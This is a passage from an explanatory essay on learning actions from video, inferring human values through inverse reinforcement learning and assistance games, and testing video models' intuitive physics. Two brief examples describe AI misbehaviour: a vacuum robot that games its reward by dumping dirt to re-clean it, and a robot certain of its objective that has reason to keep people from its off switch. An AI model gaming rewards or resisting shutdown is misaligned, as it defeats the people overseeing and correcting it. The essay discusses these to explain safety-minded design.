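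The networks could pack the whole next frame into the code, so the researchers restricted how much it could hold, for example by adding noise. To test whether the code still held the whole frame, they spliced unrelated clips together. The prediction error at the join at least doubled, so the code was not simply storing the next frame. They also took the code from a clip of a man walking left and applied it to a flying ball, which then moved left.

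A robot can't learn from these codes alone which command produces which effect, so the researchers trained a small controller on recordings of a robot arm with known commands. Its best version planned arm movements that ended about 10 centimetres from the target, compared with 15 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 5 for the best model trained with known actions from the start. The researchers compared these plans with recorded movements and did not run them on a real arm. Schmidt and Jiang's *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) describes an earlier method of this kind, whose final stage also needed either some labelled actions or rewards.

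This work greatly reduces the need for labelled actions, but it doesn't remove the causal problem. *OnlyAct* (2026), like other work in this line, defines an action as a change that the agent or the camera causes, but the network's input shows only the change. A code for "the hand and the pan moved left" doesn't record which moved the other. People in videos also act for reasons. Staff fetch a mop when there is soup on the floor, and a model that has seen this often enough could predict soup from mops well without learning that the spill is why they fetched the mop.

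### How much action, and of what kind

A learner can find out what causes what without acting if someone else changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the rest, and the learner can tell that this is the case. For example, a film of a toddler dropping her spoon from a high chair twenty times gives the viewer a reasonably good experiment. Text also helps, because people often write down why they did something.

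Recordings of other people are a much poorer guide to the learner's own mistakes. No expert drove with a brake light that stayed off as she approached a pedestrian, and the network trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan had no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. Here the learner has to act, or somebody has to show it how to recover from errors like its own. A small amount of either can be enough if the learner has already watched a good deal, or if it has only a few explanations to choose between. Tens of attempts were enough in two of de Haan's tasks, though those had a clear score and only a few inputs. The competing explanations should also predict different results for each attempt. The assistant learns something from turning the television down only because the two explanations predict different amounts of noise.

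Unlike experiments in *Pong*, experiments with social norms can upset people. The assistant could find out whether anybody minds about the unlabelled chair by sitting in it, but that would annoy Mr Hale, and a robot model used in a thousand care homes might repeat the experiment on a thousand residents. She would also learn little from his annoyance about what she had done wrong, which is why Turing wanted teachers to have a language as well as punishments. It would be much better for a colleague to mention the chair before she sat down.

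## The case for reading values off human behaviour

Stuart Russell proposes that machines should learn what people want by observing their behaviour, much as a person would. If Mr Hale walks past three empty armchairs every morning to reach the one by the window, a new assistant can work out that he wants that chair, even if nobody mentions it to her.

Russell's proposal starts from an objection to the way engineers normally build AI, which he calls the standard model in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). They give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the best way of achieving it, much as LeCun's design does with its task and guardrail objectives. Russell considers this a mistake because outside the laboratory hardly anybody can state an objective completely and correctly. In an example from a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets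 the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Russell proposes three principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses "behaviour" broadly, to include requests, commands, failures to act and the things people have built. The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine under control. A robot that is sure it should vacuum the lounge during lunch has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. If it is unsure, it can treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that they want it to stop.

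### From conduct to rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers rewards from behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the rewards and the machine looks for the behaviour that earns the most. In an example from the University of Washington, an engineer using the ordinary method would reward a tennis robot for scoring points, while a robot using the inverse method would watch professionals and infer that they are trying to score.

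Suppose a robot watches staff at a care home carry lunch to the dining room. The way through the lounge takes 20 seconds but wakes a resident who naps there. The corridor takes 40 seconds and disturbs nobody. The staff take the corridor on eight of ten trips.

The designer first picks features that might matter to the staff, in this case the walking time *t*, in tens of seconds, and the number of residents woken, *d*. In the version that Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

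*R* = *w*ₜ*t* + *w*_d*d*

Suppose the robot has already inferred from other walks that *w*ₜ is −1, so only *w*_d is unknown. To infer it, the robot needs a rule for predicting behaviour from rewards. A common rule assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option, with each option's probability proportional to *e* to the power of its reward.

If the robot starts with *w*_d = 0, the lounge has a reward of −2 and the corridor −4. The rule then predicts that staff will take the corridor on only 12% of trips and wake 0.88 residents per trip. They actually woke 0.2 per trip, so the robot keeps lowering *w*_d and predicting again until the two figures match, which happens when *w*_d is about −3.4. Apparently the staff consider waking somebody about as bad as walking for another 34 seconds.

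A machine that copied the staff would learn to take the corridor most of the time. On a day when the lounge was empty, it would probably still go the long way round, while the robot that had learned the weights would usually take the short cut. This ability to adapt is the method's main attraction. The robot still needs a world model to predict who will wake up. The method also depends on the designer's choice of features. If the designer had left out sleeping residents, the robot might have concluded that the staff liked the corridor.

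### When the person can teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the rewards it infers. One is that a robot that sees somebody wanting coffee every morning could start wanting coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for her. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving her reward function.

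The method's second flaw is that it assumes people do each task as efficiently as they can, which is often a poor way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. In their example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

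Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that began by considering every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and that assumes she made what she likes best, now estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gets more overall.

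For years researchers tried assistance games only on very small problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant could see its human partner's actions but not the house plan. In one case it built the walls too high, and when its partner broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

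This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, although the person's goal was only a structure made of blocks. The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. Simulated people that only pursued the reward predicted real players' actions badly and built much faster than real players did, so the researchers chose a simulation that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Even in Minecraft, then, building a good helper took data on how people actually behave. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds to the theory with efficient methods for both partners to learn over repeated encounters.

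### Learning altruism from onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to something closer to a moral value. They argue that a machine should absorb the values of the community it works in, as children do, instead of following one universal code. Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author who had earlier studied altruism in toddlers with Rodolfo Barragan, says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

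The researchers recruited 300 US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in neighbouring kitchens had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they could, with three onions in each. The participant's onions were near the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further to get onions. The participant could leave an onion for the other cook on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup. Participants didn't know that the other cook was a program, which asked for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

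In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically reliable but much smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21). *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers found that gender and political leaning also affected sharing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was cultural.

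Participants then swapped sides for a round, and the program helped half of them. Those it had helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the rest hardly changed. The researchers used only the first round to train their AI agents.

From that round they extracted 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of them she gave it away. The researchers described each moment with 18 numbers, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook had an onion. A small neural network turned these into a reward, in place of the weighted sum in the lunch example. The program trained an agent to maximise that reward, compared how often the agent and the participants were in each situation, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. It did this separately for the two groups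 and for two artificial sets of recordings, one in which every onion went to the other cook and one in which none did.

The reward functions reflected the difference between the groups. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways, making it easier or harder to help, and applied the same functions without further training. In all six layouts, the function learned from Latino participants gave sharing more weight relative to cooking.

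The last test replaced onions with money. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both had unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. However, the researchers had converted "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" by hand. They used 0.27 and 0.08 as the rewards for the other agent's having money. An agent that gets more reward when another agent has money will tend to give more away, so this result shows little about what the machine had understood. The researchers had already done the difficult step of recognising that giving away an onion is like giving away money.

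No people played the donation game either, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge both points, and also that they used a single act, handing over an onion, to represent altruism throughout. They didn't ask participants what they approved of. At most, the agents learned a descriptive norm, which is how much people in each group tend to help on average, and that average may describe few of the group's members. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, expects the method to scale with more data, according to the University of Washington. More data would help with the variety of situations, but the agents would still learn only a group average, though a more precise one.

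These agents also adopted the participants' rewards as their own, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned against. An agent that values its own onions at 1 and somebody else's at 0.27 imitates a slightly generous cook fairly well. But a care-home robot has no use for soup of its own, so it should value only the soup that other people get.

Such a robot would also have to serve many residents at once. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study a robot that watches several people choose and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person has a reason to exaggerate. Mr Hale might refuse every other chair, even on days when he doesn't much mind where he sits, so that the robot gives his wishes more weight. Having to stand would discourage him from exaggerating, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far such inconveniences keep people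 honest.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

The main objection to reading values off behaviour is that the same behaviour fits many different values. Russell himself helped to establish this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), written with Andrew Ng, which identifies the problem as a key issue. The simplest example, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a reward function that is zero everywhere. It fits everybody's behaviour, because if nothing matters, nothing could be better than what a person did. Ng and Russell suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

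That remedy assumes that the person is good at getting what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered a machine that must also work out how rational she is. It then has to infer both her reward function and her planner, their term for the process that leads from rewards to actions.

Suppose Mr Hale always chooses tea when the staff offer him tea or coffee. At least three combinations of planner and reward function explain this.

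| How he chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea by rote | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Three hypothetical versions of Mr Hale all choose tea over coffee. The first is rational and likes tea. The second has exactly the opposite rewards and always chooses what is worse for him. The third has no preference. Although all three behave identically, a robot built to maximise Mr Hale's reward would bring tea to the first, coffee to the second and either drink to the third.

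The same construction works for everything a person would ever do. If the reward is 1 for whatever action she would take in each situation and 0 for every other action, she is perfectly rational. If the signs are reversed, the same behaviour means she always takes the action with the lowest reward. Watching her for longer cannot distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same action in every situation she could be in.

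Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these three contain little else. A realistic account would be longer because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the unrealistic explanations.

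Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their result about opposites is firmer. Reversing all the rewards in the realistic account, along with what the planner does with them, adds hardly anything to the program's length in any reasonable programming language. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

They also give an example in which both explanations are sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite wishes.

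### How to rule out the wrong explanations

Nobody who saw Mr Hale drinking tea every day would think he hated it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge each other's wishes constantly and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. Lake and colleagues similarly argue that a learner needs some intuitive psychology to make sense of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection is strong against a machine that only observes, but much weaker against one that starts with reasonable assumptions about people.

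Some of these assumptions could come from biology. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest giving a machine motives that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment, play and fear of loss, and letting it learn the rest by observation. Without such a starting point, a household robot might recognise that the family's cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A machine that started with these motives would be very unlikely to infer that people want the opposite of everything they pursue. The motives would be less useful for deciding whether someone who skips her exercises dislikes them or is just putting them off.

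A machine also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might infer that she wanted to lose. He therefore thinks the machine must account for how human minds work, including their limited ability to look ahead. Nobody fully understands how they work, so the assumptions will always be partly wrong, and it matters how wrong they can be before the inferred values become useless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive mathematical conditions that determine which errors the standard methods can tolerate.

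Another reply is that we could watch people in more varied situations, which works well if they are rational. Watching the staff carry lunch when the lounge is empty would show whether they avoid the room or only avoid waking somebody. In the poker example, we could see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even then, an observer who concludes she wants money is assuming she isn't choosing perversely.

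The obvious way to find out whether Mr Hale likes tea is to ask him. His answer is also behaviour, and the perverse Mr Hale would give the same answer as the rational one. But in practice a machine needs only the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say about simple things, and it can then learn as much from one question as from weeks of watching. Asking is less reliable for larger questions. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

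Language models make the problem easier in practice. They are trained on many descriptions of people regretting a choice, giving in to temptation or acting out of habit, so they have learned many of the assumptions that people use to interpret each other. This doesn't formally refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because text is also behaviour and somebody still has to decide to trust the usual human interpretation. Making that decision seems much easier than writing a theory of human irrationality from scratch.

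### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that even a correct reward function may leave out something important, because a single number for each outcome doesn't record why somebody values it. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A machine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help.

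He proposes to compute an outcome's value from its own reward plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose that flu has a value of −50 for Miriam, that being healthy counts as 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about the injection itself, being vaccinated is worth

(0.10 − 0.04) × 50 = 3

If she learned she was already immune, the value would fall to zero, but a machine that had stored only the number 3 would keep recommending the injection.

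This matters most for outcomes that the machine has never seen anyone respond to. De Font-Reaulx has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody has seen him run away from one there. Anyone can still infer from his wish to stay healthy that he doesn't want one there. People's values cover far more situations than they will ever be in, and he thinks a machine can infer the values it hasn't seen people act on only if it knows how people's values depend on each other.

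His criticism applies more to the way researchers use inverse reinforcement learning than to the method itself. The robot in the lunch example learned that staff mind waking people, which already explains why they avoid the lounge. It could learn this because its designer had chosen a feature close to what the staff cared about. Choosing "vaccinated" as the feature instead of "has flu", or "onion" instead of "resource", gives a reward function that fits the observed behaviour but is of little use elsewhere.

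Perhaps Mr Hale sits in his chair because he can see the car park through the window and likes to know when his daughter arrives. A robot that had learned only how much he values the chair, not why, would keep it free for him even after builders had boarded up the window. If it had also learned that he watches for his daughter, it could offer him a seat by the front door.

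## What models trained on video know about the physical world

A robot that has worked out what people want still has to predict what its own actions will do, such as which route to the dining room will wake a sleeping resident. LeCun expects machines to learn most of this from video. Researchers have checked this by giving video models tests like those psychologists give infants, and the results seem to conflict. In February 2025, V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98% on one such test, IntPhys. In June it scored 54% on a harder version, where guessing gives 50%.

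### How to measure a model's surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, made the infant test out of V-JEPA's own training task. V-JEPA had learned by predicting the embeddings of missing parts of a video. The researchers now gave it the first few frames of a clip, let it predict the embeddings of the frames that followed, and compared these with the embeddings of what actually came next:

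surprise = ‖predicted embeddings − actual embeddings‖₁

They moved this window along the clip and averaged the errors. Then they did the same with a second clip that differed only in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They counted V-JEPA as right if its average error was larger on the impossible clip.

The researchers trained the model to predict a block of the picture that stayed hidden for the whole clip, not to predict what would happen next. Another version that also had to predict the last quarter of each clip did slightly worse on the test.

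V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple animated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, a similar test, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are language models that also accept video. The language models don't predict video, so they were asked which of two clips was impossible.

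V-JEPA succeeded mostly on tests involving single objects. On IntPhys, a smaller version scored between 84% and 86% on whether objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move without jumps. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether objects need support, though untrained networks scored 58%, so the clips must have differed in ways unrelated to physics. It did no better than untrained networks at detecting solid objects passing through each other or unrealistic collisions. The researchers suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand how they interact.

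Garrido and colleagues trained one model on only 128 hours of online tutorials, and it still scored over 70% on each of the three properties in IntPhys. An infant is awake for longer than that in its first few weeks. But the model went through the footage about 2,000 times, for a total of 30 years of viewing.

The kind of video also mattered. A model trained only on short clips of people doing something to an object, such as throwing or uncovering it, performed almost at chance, although those clips probably add up to more footage than the 128 hours of tutorials. Perhaps the clips are too short and too similar to each other to teach much physics.

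Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. This seems right for machines and for simple scenes with one or two objects, but it doesn't explain how infants acquire intuitive physics.

### A harder test

Several of the same researchers then made the test harder. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic ten-second clips, made with a video game engine, in which shadows move, objects stay out of sight for longer, and the camera often turns away and back.

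Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. If the path is clear, the ball should roll straight on, and if there is a brick in the way, it should bounce off. The other two versions swap these outcomes, so the ball bounces back on the clear path and passes through the brick. A model that always rates bouncing as less likely would be right when the path is clear and wrong when the brick is there, and would score 50%.

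| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The gap between people and models is probably even larger than it looks. People judged one clip at a time, while the video models only had to pick the impossible clip from a pair. The researchers also tried most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best run. But the scores are from 2025, and language models in particular have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Flash.

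Cosmos's 85% on IntPhys, the older test, also casts some doubt on the conclusion that models have to predict abstract summaries to learn intuitive physics. Bordes and colleagues classify Cosmos as a pixel predictor, but it scored nearly as high as V-JEPA 2.

Bordes and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA's score collapsed because the model's memory is too short. A V-JEPA model typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time. If someone spends six seconds behind a pillar, the model no longer has the frames that showed him going behind it by the time he should reappear. Skipping frames lets the model cover more seconds, but makes the motion it sees jerkier. Neither realistic scenery nor camera movement alone explains the collapse, because V-JEPA 2 scored 54% even on the easiest scenes, with plain coloured shapes, and the models were also close to chance when the camera stood still.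 Researchers could test the memory explanation directly by shortening the time that objects spend out of sight and leaving everything else in the scenes unchanged.

### Video from a child's point of view

Most of these models learned from footage that people filmed and uploaded for others to watch. Children see the same few rooms every day, in long unedited stretches, with a lot of blur when they turn their heads. Two collections of egocentric video come close to what children see. SAYCam has 472 hours from three children aged 6 to 32 months, and BabyView has about 868 hours from 34 children.

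The V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam scored 0.50 on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.52. (Bordes and colleagues' figure for V-JEPA 2 is higher because they reported its best run.) Su and colleagues also tested the model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of tutorials. It scored only 0.54, though it does reasonably well on the original IntPhys, so IntPhys 2 is too hard to show whether one kind of training video is better than another.

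The SAYCam model also had very little training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from its saved training record that it had processed only about 260 hours of video in total. That is less than one full pass through SAYCam, and roughly a thousandth of the training that the tutorial model got. Su and colleagues themselves caution that SAYCam is far smaller than a child's real visual experience.

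Their model also learned from video without sound, whereas a child hears the cup hit the floor. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) notes that existing tests also lack sound, and introduces pairs of clips that a model can tell apart only by using both sight and sound.

Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView for longer, with about 1,500 hours of viewing. It scored near 50% on the test DeepMind made for PLATO and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. This failure is more informative because larger V-JEPA models do well on IntPhys. But it doesn't show that models learn poorly from children's video, because 1,500 hours is a small fraction of 30 years and the network was much smaller than the best ones.

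### Two frames and a nudge

A different method gets much more out of the same recordings. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network, Ψ, on pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It receives the whole first frame, *f*₁, and a random tenth of the second, *m*, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame, *f*₂. Training minimises the squared error

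‖*f*₂ − Ψ(*f*₁, *m*)‖²

This network predicts pixels, but the visible tenth of the second frame largely prevents the blur that made LeCun give up on pixels. If a white ball could have gone left or right, one white patch on the left shows that it went left. The researchers found that revealing a tenth of the second frame removed about 90% of the prediction error. The network can take the appearance of things from the first frame and needs the patches mainly to determine how those things moved.

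Once the network is trained, the researchers get answers from it by changing its input slightly and seeing how its prediction changes. To track a point, they mark it in the first frame and look for the mark in the predicted second frame. To judge distance, they do the same with two pictures of a scene taken from side-by-side positions, since nearer things shift more between the two. To find the edges of an object, they change the input as if one small patch of the object had moved. If the patch is on the handle of a mug, the network predicts that the whole mug moves and the table doesn't, so the pixels that move in the prediction make up the mug.

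The network learned these things without labels. Trained on BabyView, it judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It found objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of hand-labelled pictures, though not as well as the best of them. It performed similarly on most tasks when the researchers used only 132 hours of recordings from one child, and even when they showed it those recordings just once, in order of the child's age.

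To test intuitive physics, Aw and colleagues filmed a hand moving one or two objects. The clips check, for example, whether the network predicts that an object moves as one piece, that something resting on a moving object goes with it, and that a push passes from one object to the next. The network is given the hand's final position and predicts the rest of the second frame. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than to the first. The network and the standard V-JEPA 2 both scored nearly 100% in most categories, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not.

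Su and colleagues' negative result therefore seems to be due more to V-JEPA than to children's video, though the two tests have little in common. In Aw and colleagues' test, the hand's final position is already in the input, less than half a second passes, and nothing goes out of sight. Their network couldn't be used for most of IntPhys 2, because it takes only two frames as input and has no memory of earlier ones. Aw and colleagues say they did not test object permanence and want to extend the method to it.

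The researchers describe their position as a mild form of nativism, in which the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for asking questions are innate and everything else is learned. The network learned which pixels move together, but the researchers built into those procedures the idea that a group of pixels that move together is an object. This idea is very close to the first principle on Spelke's list, that an object holds together.

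### When a large error isn't surprise

The scores from V-JEPA rest on the assumption that a model's prediction error measures something like surprise at a physical impossibility. Two studies from November 2026 give reasons to doubt this. Xu and Cai marked where and when the impossible event becomes visible in each clip, and measured the error only there. For an early version of their BabyView model, this error and the usual measure, the error over the whole picture, gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs of clips. In 19 of these, the usual measure gave the right answer even though the error was not higher where the impossible event happened.

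When tested on whether objects move along continuous paths, the SAYCam model scored about 80% with the usual method but 54% when measured only at the relevant spot in the picture, so most of its apparent success came from other parts of the picture. With the same change in measurement, the score of a large V-JEPA model trained on two million internet videos rose from about 68% to 73%, which suggests that it was reacting to the relevant part.

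*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 using simulations of a ball falling towards a platform. The platform either was solid or had an opening under the ball, and the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, larger error | Impossible, smaller error |
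| Opening | Impossible, larger error | Possible, smaller error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was larger whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything for it to land on. The error depended on the kind of motion, not on whether the motion was possible. When the researchers chose a cut-off above which an error would count as surprise, the model was right 81% of the time over the opening but only 27% of the time on the solid platform, where normal landings counted as surprising.

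A V-JEPA 2 model had a larger error on a video of one repeated frame than on the original video, even though hardly anything is easier to predict than a still image. Changing the colours throughout a clip made the error smaller.

A model that predicts falling better than stopping would score 50% on scenes like the silver ball and the brick. This may partly explain why V-JEPA 2 got 46% on solidity in IntPhys 2 when the camera stood still. The same bias can't explain V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys, because that test also uses sets of four clips in which each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. In simple scenes, V-JEPA evidently expects hidden objects to continue to exist, but solidity was already one of its weak points in Garrido and colleagues' results.

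### Asking a probe instead

If a model's prediction error is a poor guide to what it knows, researchers can look for the knowledge directly in its internal states. They record these states for many clips of physically possible and impossible events, then train a probe to tell the two kinds apart.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, did this for three video generators. Such a generator turns random noise into a video by removing the noise step by step. The researchers ran this process backwards on real test clips and recorded the network's states at each stage. Using the states of WAN, the best of the three, a simple probe judged 81% of clips correctly on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a V-JEPA 2 model. The compressed video that goes into the generator gave only 50%, so the information must arise inside the network. This weakens LeCun's case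 against generative models. In these simple scenes, learning to produce video seems to teach a network at least as much about which events are possible as learning to predict embeddings does.

On IntPhys 2, all the models, including the generators and V-JEPA 2, scored between about 55% and 68% with the same method. Hristov and colleagues got 58% for V-JEPA 2 with their own simple probe, and 49% from the internal states of a model that fills in missing pixels.

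More powerful probes detect more information about physical plausibility. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a probe that can compare different moments of a clip. It classified between 64% and 83% of IntPhys 2 clips correctly, depending on the model. Their stricter headline score counts a scene as right only if both possible clips are rated more plausible than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two of four clips, so guessing gives 1 in 6, or about 17%. The best average was 74%, for the original VideoMAE. Its successor VideoMAEv2, the pixel-filling model that V-JEPA had easily beaten on surprise, averaged 59%. However, the test set had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

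These scores are much higher than 57.5%, but they measure something different. The probe was trained on 604 IntPhys 2 clips labelled as possible or impossible, so it had been taught what this test's impossible events look like. The surprise method uses no labelled examples, and neither did the psychologists who showed infants the drawbridge. A good probe score means that the model's states contain enough information to work out the answer, not that the model itself expected anything.

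The probe may not even rely on the order of events. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip, most scores fell sharply, but V-JEPA 2.1's score stayed exactly the same. If a ball changes colour behind a screen, a probe could detect that some frames contain a red ball and others a blue one, whatever order the frames are in.

On the older tests, V-JEPA scores much higher when researchers probe its internal states than when they measure its surprise. Punzo and colleagues compiled nearly 5,000 pairs of clips, mostly from InfLevel and GRASP, where V-JEPA's surprise scores had been 62% and 66%. Their best probe of V-JEPA classified both clips correctly in 95% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. So V-JEPA's states contain a good deal of information about gravity and solidity that doesn't show up in its prediction error.

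### What generated videos get wrong

Researchers can also judge video generators by what they produce. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained generators on clips from a simple simulator in which balls move according to known laws. According to a summary by Esmati and colleagues, making the models larger did not help them with motions outside the range they had trained on, and the models instead imitated the closest training example. A model trained only on slow balls, for instance, would tend to slow a fast one down to a familiar speed. Similarly, a network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity.

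Esmati and colleagues used clips from the same simulator to test what the three generators' internal states contain. They could recover a flying ball's starting position almost exactly from each generator's states, and its starting speed nearly as well. Kang and colleagues trained different models, so the two studies are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that a generator can encode a ball's speed and still produce the wrong continuation.

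One possible reason is that the information is mostly in layers that have less effect on the videos. When the researchers disturbed one layer at a time, the videos got worst when the damage was to the early layers, and in one model also the late ones, but the probes did best in the middle layers. Esmati and colleagues caution that none of this proves that the networks represent physical laws.

Physics-IQ, a 2025 test by Saman Motamed and colleagues, uses real footage and covers liquids, light, magnetism and heat as well as solid objects. Garrido and colleagues cite it as evidence that the video generators of the time had an incomplete understanding of physics. Those generators are now out of date, and newer ones may well produce much more realistic splashes, but realism is weak evidence of understanding physics because viewers seldom know exactly where the drops should have landed. A robot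 that uses predictions to plan needs them to be right for its actual situation, even an unusual one, and Kang and colleagues' models failed in unusual situations.

### Things that go out of sight

Test results differ most on object permanence. V-JEPA does very well on it in IntPhys, while Aw and colleagues' network can't attempt the task. On IntPhys 2, the best permanence score for any video model was 68%, by V-JEPA on videos with a moving camera, while people scored over 99%. How long an object stays hidden probably explains much of the difference between the tests. If the object is hidden so briefly that the frames from before it disappeared are still in the model's input window, the model can pass without remembering anything.

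Language models that accept pictures have similar trouble. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) placed simulated objects in reconstructions of real places, let them fall and collide, and produced 141,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. On the permanence questions, which are about objects that are no longer visible, the largest models from each family averaged 27%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The best-ranked open models reached around 45%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best on the test as a whole, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

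Cavada and colleagues also covered the part of the picture that a question was about. A few models then did better, so they must have been relying on what they had learned from text about such objects, and seeing the object had only made their answers worse. That kind of knowledge is useful for estimating what a teddy bear weighs, but a robot can't use it to determine whether somebody is still behind a pillar.

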